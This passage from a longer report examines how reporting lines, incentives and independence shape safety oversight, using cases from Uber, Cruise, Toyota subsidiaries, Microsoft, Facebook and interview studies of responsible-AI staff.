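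The remedies only partly separated certification from development. Toyota took over supervision of Daihatsu's certification and a leading role in its product development and procurement, according to the Associated Press' *Toyota will oversee model certification at subsidiary Daihatsu after safety testing scandal*. This gave certification staff some protection from Daihatsu's managers, but Toyota also sells cars that Daihatsu makes. Toyota later had irregularities in its own certification and divided responsibility between its technology chief, who makes the decisions during development, and its quality chief, Motor1 reported. Hino promised new structures for development and certification, but Toyota (2022) did not expect immediate results.

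### Four degrees of independence

ISO 26262, an international standard first published in 2011, gives carmakers a precise scale for how independent a safety reviewer should be. It covers electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Developers rate each hazard from A to D according to how badly it could injure someone, how often the dangerous situation arises and how easily a driver could avoid harm. The most serious hazards, rated D, require the most independent safety assessment.

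| Level | Who may carry out the review |
|---|---|
| I0 | The standard recommends a review, by anyone except the person who did the work |
| I1 | The standard requires a review, by anyone except the person who did the work |
| I2 | Someone outside the team, with a different immediate manager |
| I3 | Someone independent of the responsible department in management, resources and release authority |

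The strictest level covers three of the ways a department can influence a reviewer: it can affect the reviewer's career through its managers, give the review too little money or time, or control the decision on whether the product is ready. NASA's safety staff before the Columbia accident would not have met the requirement on resources, because they depended on the programs they checked. Emissions tests fall outside the standard, but by Ogiso's account Hino's engine developers falsified their own results, and that testing arrangement would not satisfy even I2.

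However, under I3 the assessor can only recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection. The standard protects the honesty of that advice, but the company's managers decide whether to release the product and can ignore the recommendation.

### Uber's part-time safety manager

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself, and the operator who should have been watching the road was streaming a television show on a phone. In its 2019 findings, the NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed weak risk assessment and supervision at Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG), the division that developed the car.

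ATG employed more than 1,000 people, but the NTSB found that it had no safety division and nobody who worked only on safety. The head of operations was also the safety manager, despite having no experience in safety management. The same person was therefore responsible for both running the test fleet and judging whether it was safe.

In autumn 2017, ATG cut the operators in each car from two to one. ATG said this let it increase the number of test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second operator's task simple enough for one person to do both jobs. But the remaining operator now had to look away from the road to use the tablet. The cars had cameras facing the operators, but supervisors rarely checked the recordings. In the year before the crash, the recordings they did check showed 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

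ATG's engineers had also switched off the Volvo's own automatic braking because its radar might interfere with Uber's. In Volvo's simulations of the crash, that braking system avoided hitting the woman in 17 of 20 variations and slowed the car to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber's software was not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk, although the test fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times. To limit false alarms, the software also delayed braking for one second after detecting an emergency.

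Each choice had a technical or operational reason, but together they left one person as the main protection against a collision. A safety manager outside operations would have had a better chance of noticing this and less reason to welcome the extra test cars.

After the crash, ATG created a separate safety department under an experienced safety manager. It moved operational safety and training into that department from development and testing. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop. ATG also put a second operator back in each car and installed cameras that sounded an alert when the driver looked away.

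The NTSB thought the organizational changes might bring the most lasting benefit, but their effect is hard to measure. ATG had also improved its software, and in its own simulation the new version braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. When testing resumed, ATG limited it to a one-mile loop at no more than 25 miles per hour. It expected a full safety management system to take four to five years, but Uber agreed to sell the division to Aurora in December 2020, before that time was up.

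### Cruise and its parent

GM bought Cruise in 2016 and owned about 79% of it by 2023. On the evening of October 2 that year, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her, stopped for less than a tenth of a second, then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, after which the car was programmed to pull over. If the software had detected a frontal impact, the car would have made an emergency stop.

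Cruise and GM hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review what Cruise then told regulators. In the report, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission, the firm found that an engineer had told colleagues about the dragging by 3:45 the next morning, and that more than 100 employees knew about it before that day's meetings with regulators. Cruise's representatives did not bring up the dragging in those meetings. They planned to show a full video and wait for questions, but internet problems interrupted the video in several meetings.

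Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, tightly controlled what the media received, according to people Quinn Emanuel interviewed. Nobody had the same control over briefings to regulators. Cruise's chief legal officer and its vice president for global government affairs went into briefings without knowing that the robotaxi had dragged the pedestrian. Some of their colleagues learned of it "on the fly", while watching the video with officials, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

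Cruise's written reports to the federal road safety regulator had a similar weakness. A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first one. Company rules required approval from a deputy general counsel and a communications director, but not from an engineer or a safety officer. The first two reports left out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel recommended that a chief safety officer or senior engineer approve future reports together with a lawyer, and that a small regulatory team report directly to the chief executive.

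Vogt and the chief operating officer, Gil West, also decided whether the cars would keep driving. On October 3, the safety and engineering teams asked whether Cruise should ground its fleet until it had a fix. The two executives decided that there was too little data to justify this, given the cars' overall safety record. Cruise counted the accident as its first pedestrian injury in over five million miles. One injury in that distance is statistically consistent with a true rate anywhere from about one in 900,000 miles to one in 200 million. The data were too sparse to justify grounding the fleet or to show that the danger was small. As at NASA, the people who were worried had to prove that there was a danger.

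California suspended Cruise's permit on October 24. In November, Cruise recalled 950 driving systems for a software update that would have kept the car still after the collision.

It is less clear how much GM knew during those weeks. Quinn Emanuel, whose review focused on Cruise's staff, observed that Cruise "largely operates independently of GM". The third report to the federal regulator, which Cruise wrote after consulting GM, was the first to mention the dragging. GM may have insisted on the disclosure, but California had already made the dragging public, so Cruise could no longer keep it secret.

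Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. The firm had not interviewed the regulators, and its clients were Cruise and GM. In a November 2024 agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence an investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine.

Because Cruise operated independently, GM had little influence over its daily decisions but bore a large share of its losses. The crisis undercut Barra's plan to turn GM into a "transportation company of the future" (Insurance Journal, *GM’s Cruise Owns Up to Robotaxi Mess*, 2024). GM replaced much of Cruise's leadership, and in December 2024 it stopped funding the robotaxi business after spending more than $10 billion. It gave commercial reasons, mainly growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

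A parent company can end a unit's risks by cutting off its funding, but this is a crude form of control. To keep Cruise operating but make it safer, GM would have needed a say in earlier decisions, such as whether to ground the fleet. It would also have needed direct access to the engineers' findings, because Cruise's leaders could otherwise choose what to pass on.

### What a different structure would have changed

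The reporting line mattered most at Uber, where one person was responsible for both operating the fleet and limiting its risks. At Hino, too, a separate test department would have made it harder for engine developers to falsify their own results. Cruise could have remedied the omissions in its reports to the federal regulator more simply, by requiring an engineer's approval without moving anyone to a different department.

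Daihatsu's failures had more to do with metrics and deadlines. An independent test department might have reported failures more honestly, but with the same unrealistic launch dates and too few cars for crash tests, it would still have faced pressure to pass every test on the first attempt. Metrics also mattered at Uber, which gave up a layer of protection to run more test cars.

Some of the mistakes would probably have happened under any organizational structure. Engineers sometimes misunderstand a complicated product, as GM's did with the airbags, and Cruise's software would have misinterpreted an unusual collision no matter who its developers reported to. Structure had more effect on how long mistakes lasted and who heard about them. Within about six hours, Cruise's engineer had worked out what happened, yet California's Department of Motor Vehicles learned of the dragging from another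 government agency.

The NTSB was the only investigator not hired by a company involved. According to Insurance Journal (2014), Valukas found that Barra and other top officials had known few details about the switch. He chaired a law firm that GM used. Kaiami did not blame Toyota, and Quinn Emanuel held Cruise's leaders responsible. These conclusions may be correct, since bad news often failed to reach the top. But companies that choose and pay their investigators have the same conflict of interest as the Gujarat factories, so their inquiries are more reliable on what happened inside a unit than on what its parent company did wrong.

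## Security at Microsoft and user safety at Facebook

Since 2002, Microsoft has run security from a central group, then moved that group into its cloud and legal divisions, and later appointed security chiefs for its engineering divisions. Comparing these arrangements within one company avoids some of the differences that complicate comparisons between companies, although Microsoft's business changed almost as much as its structure. Facebook, now Meta, had a similar conflict over harmful content, because measures that protected users could also reduce their use of the product.

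### A central group from 2002

In 2001, a small Microsoft team called the Secure Windows Initiative helped developers make individual features safer. One of its founders, Michael Howard, recalls in Microsoft's *Celebrating 20 years of Trustworthy Computing* (2022) that this worked well but the team could not reach enough developers. The same year, two computer worms, Code Red and Nimda, hit Microsoft products and led some customers to reconsider using its web server. Microsoft then paused development of .NET, its programming platform, while it trained the engineers and searched for flaws.

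On January 15, 2002, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates told all employees that when new features conflicted with security, "we need to choose security", according to a copy of the email published by The Register. A central group, Trustworthy Computing, led the effort and introduced a standard process for writing secure software. As part of that process, a team independent of the developers did a final review before release.

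The central group could not do all the work itself. David Weston, who tested Windows for weaknesses in those years, had assumed that a company could secure a product by hiring more security engineers. He concluded that there would never be enough of them and that security depended mostly on good engineering by everyone else.

### Into the divisions in 2014

In September 2014, Microsoft broke up the group. Infosecurity Magazine's *End of an Icon* reported that one part joined the legal department and another joined the Cloud and Enterprise Division. Some of the group's members lost their jobs in a wider round of layoffs, according to SecurityWeek.

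The head of Trustworthy Computing, Scott Charney, defended the move in Microsoft's *Looking forward* (2014) and said he had designed it himself. He argued that the old process suited boxed software released every three years, whereas cloud services changed much faster. Inside the engineering division, his staff could make decisions faster and work more closely with the people building the cloud. They also kept responsibility for the security process across the company. His argument for closeness was reasonable, but the move put his staff in a division that was trying to catch up with Amazon.

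### A flaw that waited for a new product

In 2016, Microsoft security specialist Andrew Harris began investigating a break-in at a large technology company. ProPublica published his account in 2024. He traced a weakness to Active Directory Federation Services, a Microsoft product that lets employees log in once to reach programs on their employer's servers and in the cloud. A hacker who had broken into the employer's server could copy a private key from it, forge login tokens and enter the cloud as any user, leaving little trace.

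Harris took the finding to the Microsoft Security Response Center, which decides which reported flaws need fixing. The center declined to act because a hacker would first have to break into the customer's own server, and it counted only that break-in as crossing a security boundary.

He then asked the team that managed the product to tell customers to switch off single sign-on until Microsoft had a permanent fix. By Harris's account, a product manager, Mark Morowczynski, objected that a warning would alert attackers and that federal employees who used smart cards could no longer log in to the cloud with them. The change could also hurt Microsoft's chances of winning a huge Pentagon contract and remove an advantage over a rival, Okta. Harris recalled that Morowczynski called the refusal "a business decision, not a technical one". The team planned to replace the product eventually.

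Former members of the response center told ProPublica that product managers' pay depended on releasing new products and features that brought in revenue. One of them, Nate Warfield, said people in the cloud business won promotions for new features, not for fixing security bugs. The multitask model predicts that people rewarded this way will neglect security.

Harris also had no one independent to appeal to. Bharat Shah, who oversaw the response center, was a vice president in the cloud business. When Harris took the problem to him and another manager, they sent him back to the response center.

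Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. Four months later, investigators discovered that Russian hackers had broken into federal agencies and companies, many of them through software made by SolarWinds, and had used the weakness to steal data from the cloud. Microsoft then advised customers to turn off single sign-on in the product, as Harris had proposed three years earlier. Its president, Brad Smith, told senators that the hackers had used the technique in only 15% of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then. The replacement product became available in 2022.

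Microsoft did not dispute ProPublica's findings. It said its assessment of the flaw had gone through several reviews and "was aligned with the industry consensus", and that it weighs disruption to customers and the difficulty of an attack when deciding what to fix. There is some support for the claim of consensus. Before the security firm CyberArk publicly described the same weakness in 2017, it raised the idea in a private chat with researchers from several companies, who dismissed it.

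Harris now works for a competitor, CrowdStrike. Three former colleagues remembered him complaining about the refusal at the time, so he is unlikely to have invented the dispute later, but they were repeating what he had told them. The response center had turned him down on technical grounds before the product team raised commercial objections, so a more independent center might have made the same mistake. The product team's control matters more for the temporary fix, because the team could have warned customers whatever the response center thought and had commercial reasons not to.

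### The stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China read the Microsoft email of more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, at 22 organizations. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of government and industry experts, investigated the intrusion for the US government and published its findings in *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024).

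The hackers had forged logins with a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016 and meant to retire in March 2021. Microsoft used to replace such keys by hand, but it stopped in 2021 after a large cloud outage. It had not finished a system to replace them automatically, and no alarm warned staff when a key was too old. Customers notice an outage immediately, but an old key causes no trouble until someone steals it. A separate error let the hackers use this key, which was meant for consumer accounts, to get into government accounts.

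The State Department discovered the intrusion because it had paid for a premium license with more detailed logs. Microsoft had not noticed the intrusion, and nine months later it still did not know how the hackers had obtained the key. In September 2023, the company published a probable explanation. It soon found that it could not support this explanation, but did not correct it for six months.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's culture "deprioritized both enterprise security investments and rigorous risk management". It believed the company had drifted from Gates's 2002 instructions. The board recommended that the chief executive and directors oversee security themselves and publish a plan with deadlines. It also recommended that they consider holding back new features until security had improved substantially, and that they stop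 charging extra for basic security logs.

Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked, which suggests that the attack could have been stopped despite the attackers' skill. It is harder to say whether the 2014 reorganization was to blame. Former response center staff told ProPublica that the center's influence had faded over the years, but competition for cloud customers grew over the same period. A central security group might also have agreed to stop replacing keys if each replacement risked another outage.

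### Security chiefs and bonuses

Smith (2024) told Congress in *Microsoft's work to strengthen cybersecurity protection* that Microsoft accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised. The company had already announced its Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, and in 2024 it also changed reporting lines and pay.

Microsoft placed deputy security chiefs in its product teams but had them report to its chief information security officer, Igor Tsyganskiy, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft will base part of senior exec comp on security*. They can therefore learn about a product early without depending on its manager for their pay. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Names Deputy CISOs, Governance Council to Manage Security Push* lists gaming, cloud security and AI among their areas. The deputies sit on a council that approves the company's security risk assessments and determines how much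 risk is appropriate, according to Microsoft's annual report. That gives them more than an advisory role, but setting an acceptable level of risk is different from stopping a particular launch.

Senior leaders review the program every week and the board of directors hears about it every quarter, according to Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024). Security also became part of every employee's performance review.

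Starting in July 2024, cybersecurity alone determined one-third of the individual-performance part of each senior leader's bonus, according to a letter from Smith quoted by GeekWire. That part made up half of the cash bonus in fiscal 2025, and revenue and operating income determined the other half, according to Fintool's *Judson Althoff*, a summary of that executive's pay. Security therefore determined about a sixth of the bonus, or roughly $414,000 of Althoff's target of about $2.5 million. This was much more than the 4% that Boeing gave product safety in 2022, but financial results still counted three times as much as security.

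A Microsoft board committee judges each executive's security work. In 2026, CEO Satya Nadella's proposed pay fell about 6% to $90.6 million. Weak Xbox revenue had reduced his cash bonus, according to Constantin (2026) in *Microsoft says Stripe's Collison brings 'deep expertise in technology'*.

Microsoft said it had put the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers on the security program and called it the largest such effort in history. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* doubted the second claim because Microsoft had not halted development of its main software, as it had in 2002.

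By April 2025, Microsoft had nearly completed five of the program's 28 objectives and made significant progress on another 11, CIO Dive reported. According to Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026), the company had reached its target on three objectives, nearly completed three more and made significant progress on another 12. If there were still 28 objectives, Microsoft had not made significant progress on the other ten after more than two years.

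Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026) reports that phishing-resistant logins protect 99.97% of user-device combinations at the company, and that staff have removed public access from more than 732,000 resources. These are Microsoft's own counts of protections it has installed, so they are weak evidence of how many attacks still succeed. They also don't show what happens when a deputy security chief and the head of a division disagree about a launch.

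In February 2026, Hayete Gallot replaced Charlie Bell, the program's original leader, as head of security, and Bell moved to a role in engineering quality. Gallot's division also sells security products. In *Updates in two of our core priorities*, Nadella (2026) praised the division's customer growth and made Gallot accountable for those products. Sales and Microsoft's own defenses may therefore compete for the division's attention, even though its head reports to the chief executive.

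### Safety next to growth at Facebook

Facebook calls its work against harmful content and fake accounts "integrity". For several years, Javier Olivan, the head of growth, also oversaw integrity. Guy Rosen, who led it, had come from the growth organization. This structure gave integrity staff access to the people who understood the product best, but those people judged changes largely by engagement (how much users comment, share and return).

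Karen Hao described the effect on engineers in *MIT Technology Review* in 2021. Teams tested changes to the software that ranks posts and discarded a new version if it reduced engagement too much. An integrity team therefore had to show that its fix reduced harm without lowering engagement too much. Engagement is easy to measure within days, but harm may take years to appear or may happen outside Facebook.

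In 2018, Facebook changed its ranking formula to favor posts likely to attract comments and shares. Its researchers warned that the change was rewarding outrage. In 2020, integrity staff proposed removing part of the formula for more kinds of content, but Chief Executive Mark Zuckerberg did not want to go ahead if it would materially reduce engagement, according to an internal memo that *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021. Zuckerberg later called it illogical to think that Facebook promoted anger for profit, arguing that advertisers do not want their ads next to angry posts.

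Facebook also reorganized its integrity staff in December 2020, after the US election. Frances Haugen, a former product manager who copied thousands of internal documents, said the company had dissolved the Civic Integrity team. Rosen replied that Facebook had merged it into a larger central team to apply its methods more widely. Charney had given a similar reason for breaking up Microsoft's security group.

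### Private accounts for teenagers

School districts, parents and states have sued Meta over harm to minors, and their lawyers have obtained internal documents. In November 2025, *Time* described a brief from the federal case. According to the plaintiffs, researchers recommended around 2019 that Instagram make all teenagers' accounts private by default, so that adult strangers could not easily contact them.

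Meta asked its growth team to estimate the effect of the change. By 2020, the team had calculated that Instagram would lose 1.5 million monthly active teenagers a year. The plaintiffs say the policy, legal, communications, privacy and well-being teams all supported the change anyway, but Meta did not launch it that year.

The plaintiffs also say the setting would have prevented 5.4 million unwanted interactions a day, or about two billion a year. That is about 1,300 a year for each teenager the growth team expected to lose. Meta therefore had figures for both sides of the decision, although the ratio does not measure harm, because an unwanted interaction could be a tiresome message or an approach from a predator. Several departments recommended the safer choice but could not make it themselves.

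Instagram began giving new users under 16 private accounts by default in July 2021. In September 2024, it announced private accounts by default for all teenagers, although 16- and 17-year-olds could change the setting themselves. Meta said the plaintiffs had relied on "cherry-picked quotes" and that it had spent more than a decade making changes to protect teenagers. Public pressure and legislation were increasing throughout this period, so the eventual change is not good evidence that the safety staff had gained influence.

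Juries ruled against Meta in two other cases in March 2026. One in New Mexico ordered it to pay $375 million for violating the state's consumer protection law, and one in Los Angeles found Meta and YouTube negligent in the case of a young woman who had started using their products as a child. Meta disagreed with both verdicts. As in the earlier budget example, such costs will deter a growth team only if the team has to pay them.

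### Lobbyists and content rules

Facebook's public policy department maintained relationships with governments and also helped write and apply the rules on what users could post. In 2020, Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, called this arrangement a core problem because people responsible for keeping governments happy would tend to favor the powerful.

Stamos was responding to a case in India. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that Facebook's top policy executive there, Ankhi Das, had opposed applying the hate-speech rules to a politician from the ruling party and had warned that punishing the party's politicians would hurt the company's business. Facebook acknowledged that she had raised concerns about the political consequences but said they were not the only factor in its decision. Facebook banned the politician a few weeks after the report.

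More broadly, Facebook has answered that it applies its rules without regard to party and that policy staff are only one of several groups it consults. Someone who knows a country's politics can also spot a threat that a reviewer in California would miss. A company could still use that knowledge by asking policy staff for advice while giving the decision to someone with no responsibility for government relations.

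### Automating the risk review

Before Meta launched a new feature, specialists used to check whether it could invade users' privacy, harm minors or spread dangerous content. In May 2025, NPR reported from internal documents that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these risk assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire, and an AI system would usually list the risks and the requirements for launch immediately. The team itself would then confirm that it had met those requirements.

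Meta said it wanted to simplify decisions, was automating only low-risk ones, and would still have people examine new and complex issues. But NPR found the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. In October 2025, Meta cut jobs in its risk organization and said automation had reduced the need for manual reviews.

Automatic review could be an improvement for routine changes, because specialists with a long queue may approve small changes with little scrutiny, while software can ask every team the same questions. But a product manager who wants to launch soon now describes the product's risks, and the software relies mainly on that description. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that most product managers are not privacy experts and that the company does not mainly judge them on privacy.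 The plan changed who makes the decisions without moving any team on the organization chart. It could also affect the AI products that Meta's model-building unit supplies.

### What leaked documents can show

Internal documents are good evidence of who proposed a change, who turned it down and what the company knew at the time. The estimate of 1.5 million lost teenage users is more useful than a former employee's memory of a meeting, because Meta produced it for its own use before anyone sued.

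The selection of documents is much less reliable. Haugen, who chose what to copy, and plaintiffs' lawyers, who choose what to quote, had no reason to publicize cases in which the safety team won easily. If one company accepts 80 of 100 safety proposals and another accepts 20, but opponents publish ten rejected proposals from each, the two sets of documents will look equally bad.

Documents also record some people's views better than others'. Researchers write long reports and complain in staff forums, while executives may settle matters in conversation. Lawyers' advice is usually confidential. When the Cyber Safety Review Board asked Microsoft about its uncorrected explanation of the stolen key, the company replied that describing its deliberations would disclose legal advice. Leaks can widen this gap. After Haugen's, Facebook restricted access to some internal discussions of integrity.

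A fairer sample would include every proposal that reached a launch review in a given year, along with its predicted drawbacks, the decision and what happened to users afterwards. Meta's automated system might make this sample easier to collect because every team answers a questionnaire, but an auditor would still have to check whether the answers were true.

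## Interviews and surveys of responsible-AI staff

Three studies draw on interviews with people who work on responsible AI, a broad label for efforts to make AI systems fair, safe and accountable. Interviews can cover routine work as well as disputes, while leaked documents mostly record arguments that safety staff lost. Interviews are still selective, because people choose whether to talk.

For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) spoke to 17 people, most of them "ethics owners", whose job is to oversee ethics across several parts of a company. All had worked at companies with more than 1,000 employees and sizeable offices in California. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, Rakova, Yang and colleagues (2020) interviewed 26 people at 19 organizations in late 2019. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, mainly current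 or former ethics staff at technology and consulting firms.

The first two studies predate ChatGPT by about three years. Most of the interviewees dealt with problems such as biased algorithms rather than the dangers of frontier models, so their accounts describe an earlier kind of safety work.

### Volunteers and borrowed money

In 2019, Metcalf and colleagues found that ethics owners struggled to say where in a company their work belonged. Legal, policy, research, content moderation and product design all had some claim to it. The researchers also found uncertainty about whether ethics owners should report to an executive who focuses mainly on internal matters, such as the chief technology officer, or one who deals more with outsiders, such as the chief executive or the top lawyer.

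Of the 26 people whom Rakova and colleagues interviewed, 11 had no official role in responsible-AI work and volunteered for it on top of their jobs, and 14 worked alone. In several cases, a company set up a full-time team only after volunteers had investigated possible bias in models that were about to go into use.

The volunteers evidently cared about the work for its own sake, a motive that the simplest multitask model leaves out. But the researchers recruited people who were doing this work, so the interviews cannot show how many of their colleagues had given it up.

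Ethics staff with an official role did not necessarily have a budget. Checking a model for fairness can require staff time, a new dataset or new labels for an existing one. If the company had set aside no money for this work, ethics staff tried to persuade the product team to pay for it from its own project budget, according to Ali and colleagues. The product team then decided how much review of its own work to fund, as NASA's shuttle program did.

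### Metrics that miss prevention

Preventing harm is hard to credit in a performance review. Metcalf and colleagues observed that when ethics owners met, they nearly always discussed how to get some measure of ethics into their companies' annual reviews. Most of the people Rakova and colleagues interviewed named the lack of suitable metrics as one of their biggest problems. Their employers usually judged them on work that brought in revenue, and people who volunteered for responsible-AI work had trouble fitting it into their performance reviews at all.

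A doctoral student whom Ali and colleagues call James had interned at a company that made its money from user engagement. His task was to find evidence that the platform was causing harm in the outside world, and that ignoring the harm would lose the company more money than slowing its product down. He saw no evidence that concrete during his internship, and without it the company kept favoring changes that increased engagement.

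Inventing a metric creates other difficulties. Engineers given fairness-testing tools asked what score they had to reach, such as 80% or 85%, and often neither the law nor research provided an answer. Dave, who worked on user safety, was once told that getting the chief executive to adopt ethics as a main company metric would change everything. Such a metric might have helped, but only with the harms it measured.

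### Persuasion before a deadline

Ethics staff told Ali and colleagues that product teams were mostly friendly but resisted advice that threatened a launch date. Product teams often consulted ethics staff after training a model but shortly before releasing it, when any change had to be rushed. Reviews went better when they began while the product was still an idea.

This fits Aghion and Tirole's argument that a right to intervene is of little use without early information. However, the teams that asked for an early review may have been the ones most willing to change their plans. In that case, some of the effect attributed to timing comes from that willingness.

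Few of the staff could order a change, so they relied on diplomacy. One interviewee, Kate, avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help teams make a better product. Another, Dave, found out who had the most influence on a team before he presented his results. Ethics staff put more effort into teams that cared and sometimes gave up on the others, so the least interested teams probably got the least advice.

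A senior leader told Metcalf and colleagues that when an ethics process seems to be only an obstacle, "people literally won't do it, because they don't have to." Outside reviewers have had similar trouble. In a 2022 survey by Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini, cited by Ali and colleagues, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that the client did not carry out. The figure does not measure how often this happened to each auditor, so the 80% could include auditors whose clients usually followed their recommendations.

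Some practitioners wanted formal powers. Rakova and colleagues held a workshop at a machine learning conference with 13 small groups. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have the right to veto an AI system. A few people in the later study worked at companies that already required an impact assessment at the start of development and sent sensitive products to a committee for approval. They generally liked this arrangement, but neither study measured whether a veto or a committee changed what a company released.

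Metcalf and colleagues doubt that procedures are enough. They cite Diane Vaughan's 1996 study of the Challenger disaster, which argued that NASA's engineers and managers followed their risk procedures responsibly and, in doing so, came to treat signs of danger as normal. They also blame the common Silicon Valley beliefs that talented engineers can handle any problem, that social problems have technical solutions, and that the market rewards the best solutions. If those beliefs are the main obstacle, moving ethics staff to another department will achieve little, especially since some ethics owners shared them.

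### Reorganizations and personal risk

Informal influence depends on knowing people, and technology companies reorganize often. James had three bosses in a three-month internship and could not find out which projects others had already tried. Ali and colleagues infer that reorganizations also broke up relationships that ethics staff had spent time building.

Suppose the safety staff at Larkfield have persuaded 20 product managers to tell them about new models early, and each reorganization moves 30% of the remaining managers to other work. After three reorganizations, only about seven of the agreements will be left. A written rule requiring early notice would be more likely to last.

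Staff who raise objections alone bear the risk themselves. Dave, one interviewee, had started the AI ethics work at his company. He left because he expected that he would have to blow the whistle if a problem emerged around a launch, and he saw no protection for whistleblowers. He said people in that position were often too junior to make such decisions. Sam, another interviewee, said that loudly demanding more caution was "a risky thing to do". Many interviewees said the pressure was worse for people from marginalized backgrounds, who were often the most committed to the work.

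These interviewees described fears from their own careers, unlike the internal auditors in the experiments, but they could not say how often someone had missed a promotion for raising a warning.

### Where companies put AI governance

More recent surveys cover which department is in charge of AI governance, the policies and checks an organization applies to its own AI. The IAPP, a professional body for privacy specialists, surveyed more than 670 people in spring 2024 and reported in its *AI Governance Profession Report 2025* (2025) that 77% of their organizations were working on AI governance. The privacy department had primary responsibility at 22% of organizations, and legal and compliance at another 22%. IT followed with 17%, data governance with 10%, ethics and compliance with 6% and security with 5%. The survey did not count engineering separately.

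The person in charge ultimately reported most often to the company's top lawyer (23%), the chief executive (17%) or the chief information officer (14%). The reporting line usually depended on which department was given the work, but the IAPP suspects that executives also put the work wherever they can most easily control it. At Randstad, a staffing company, AI governance gradually moved from IT toward privacy and compliance after the chief technology officer left.

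The survey links the department leading the work to one outcome, confidence in complying with the EU's AI Act. Overall, 52% of respondents were at least somewhat confident. The share was 74% where ethics and compliance led the work, 67% where privacy led it and 36% where IT led it. The IAPP concludes that privacy and ethics departments are probably the better choice to lead.

That conclusion is weak because the Act had not yet entered into force in spring 2024, so respondents were predicting their own compliance, which is not the same as safety. Ethics departments also tended to lead at very large companies, which have more money for compliance. IT led more often at organizations that did not use AI, where only 19% of respondents were confident, partly because many thought the Act did not apply to them. The highest figure also comes from a small group of about 40 people (6% of 670).

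The survey also suggests that some of the older complaints persist. More than half of respondents said the lack of tangible metrics made it hard to report on AI governance, and 64% considered their budget too small. Departments that take on AI may also be losing staff. ISACA, an association of IT governance and security professionals, found in its 2026 privacy survey that the median privacy team had shrunk from eight people to five in a year.

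*About One In Six Companies Say No Executive Owns AI Governance* (Hinton, 2026) reports on a newer survey that asked heads of security which executive was accountable for AI governance. IANS, which sells security research, and the recruitment firm Artico Search ran the survey in 2025 and 2026.

| Company's yearly revenue | Respondents | Most common answer | Chief information officer | Head of security |
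|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 249 | Head of security | 20% | 26% |
| $1 billion to $10 billion | 192 | Chief information officer | 38% | 11% |
| $10 billion or more | 73 | Chief AI officer or head of AI (22%) | 18% | 7% |

In each group, 15% to 19% of respondents said that no single executive was accountable. At the largest companies, about three more respondents named the AI chief than named the chief information officer.

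Both surveys may partly reflect who answered them. The IAPP sought responses to its next annual survey from its own members (Jones, Kanthasamy and LaLonde, *Organizational Digital Governance Report 2025*). If it recruited the same way in 2024, the result would favor privacy departments. Also, most of the organizations surveyed use AI without building frontier models, and approving a sales chatbot is a different task from deciding whether to release a model that might help someone make a weapon.

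### What experts recommend

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey on what companies should do if they are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that would match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. The researchers sent 50 statements to 92 experts at AI companies, universities and civil society groups, and 51 replied.

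98% of respondents agreed that the companies should assess risks before release, test for dangerous capabilities, let outsiders audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and have people try to make the models misbehave. A company could adopt all of these practices with its safety staff in almost any department.

The survey measures expert opinion, so it cannot show whether AI companies with a chief risk officer, an internal audit team and a board risk committee have fewer accidents. The evidence on whether such offices work still comes mainly from banks and auditing. The 41 people who did not reply may also have been less enthusiastic about the proposals, and some respondents worked at the companies in question.

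### Who is missing from the interviews

Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people to get their 25 interviews. Many declined because of nondisclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. It is hard to tell which way this distorts the results, because the most frustrated employees may have been too afraid to talk, or contented ones may have seen no reason to. Researchers who asked interviewees to recommend others also risked hearing mainly from like-minded colleagues.

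Few of the interviewees ran products. Rakova and colleagues included six people from product management, but all six worked on responsible AI. A director outside the field, whom Ali and colleagues call Siva, said that his company had its own launch reviews and that a small fairness team could not audit every product. His point about the team's size is reasonable. He also said that ethical problems rarely came up, but he may have been wrong about that, because academics had repeatedly criticized his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

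The same researchers also contacted ten product managers they knew at large technology companies. Six replied, and only one had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company. Six acquaintances are too few to estimate how common this is, but if it is common, responsible-AI staff mostly meet the teams that already know about them, and the staff's reports of a friendly reception would be too optimistic.

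The studies mainly record how much influence staff thought they had. A specialist may take credit for a change that the product team had already planned, or may never learn that a team adopted a suggestion it had first rejected. The researchers also promised anonymity, so readers cannot match an interviewee's account to a company's structure and check whether staff with a better reporting line or their own budget had more success. To find out, a researcher would have to follow recommendations from the first review to the released product and ask the product managers why they accepted or refused each one.

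## Google and DeepMind from 2014 to 2026

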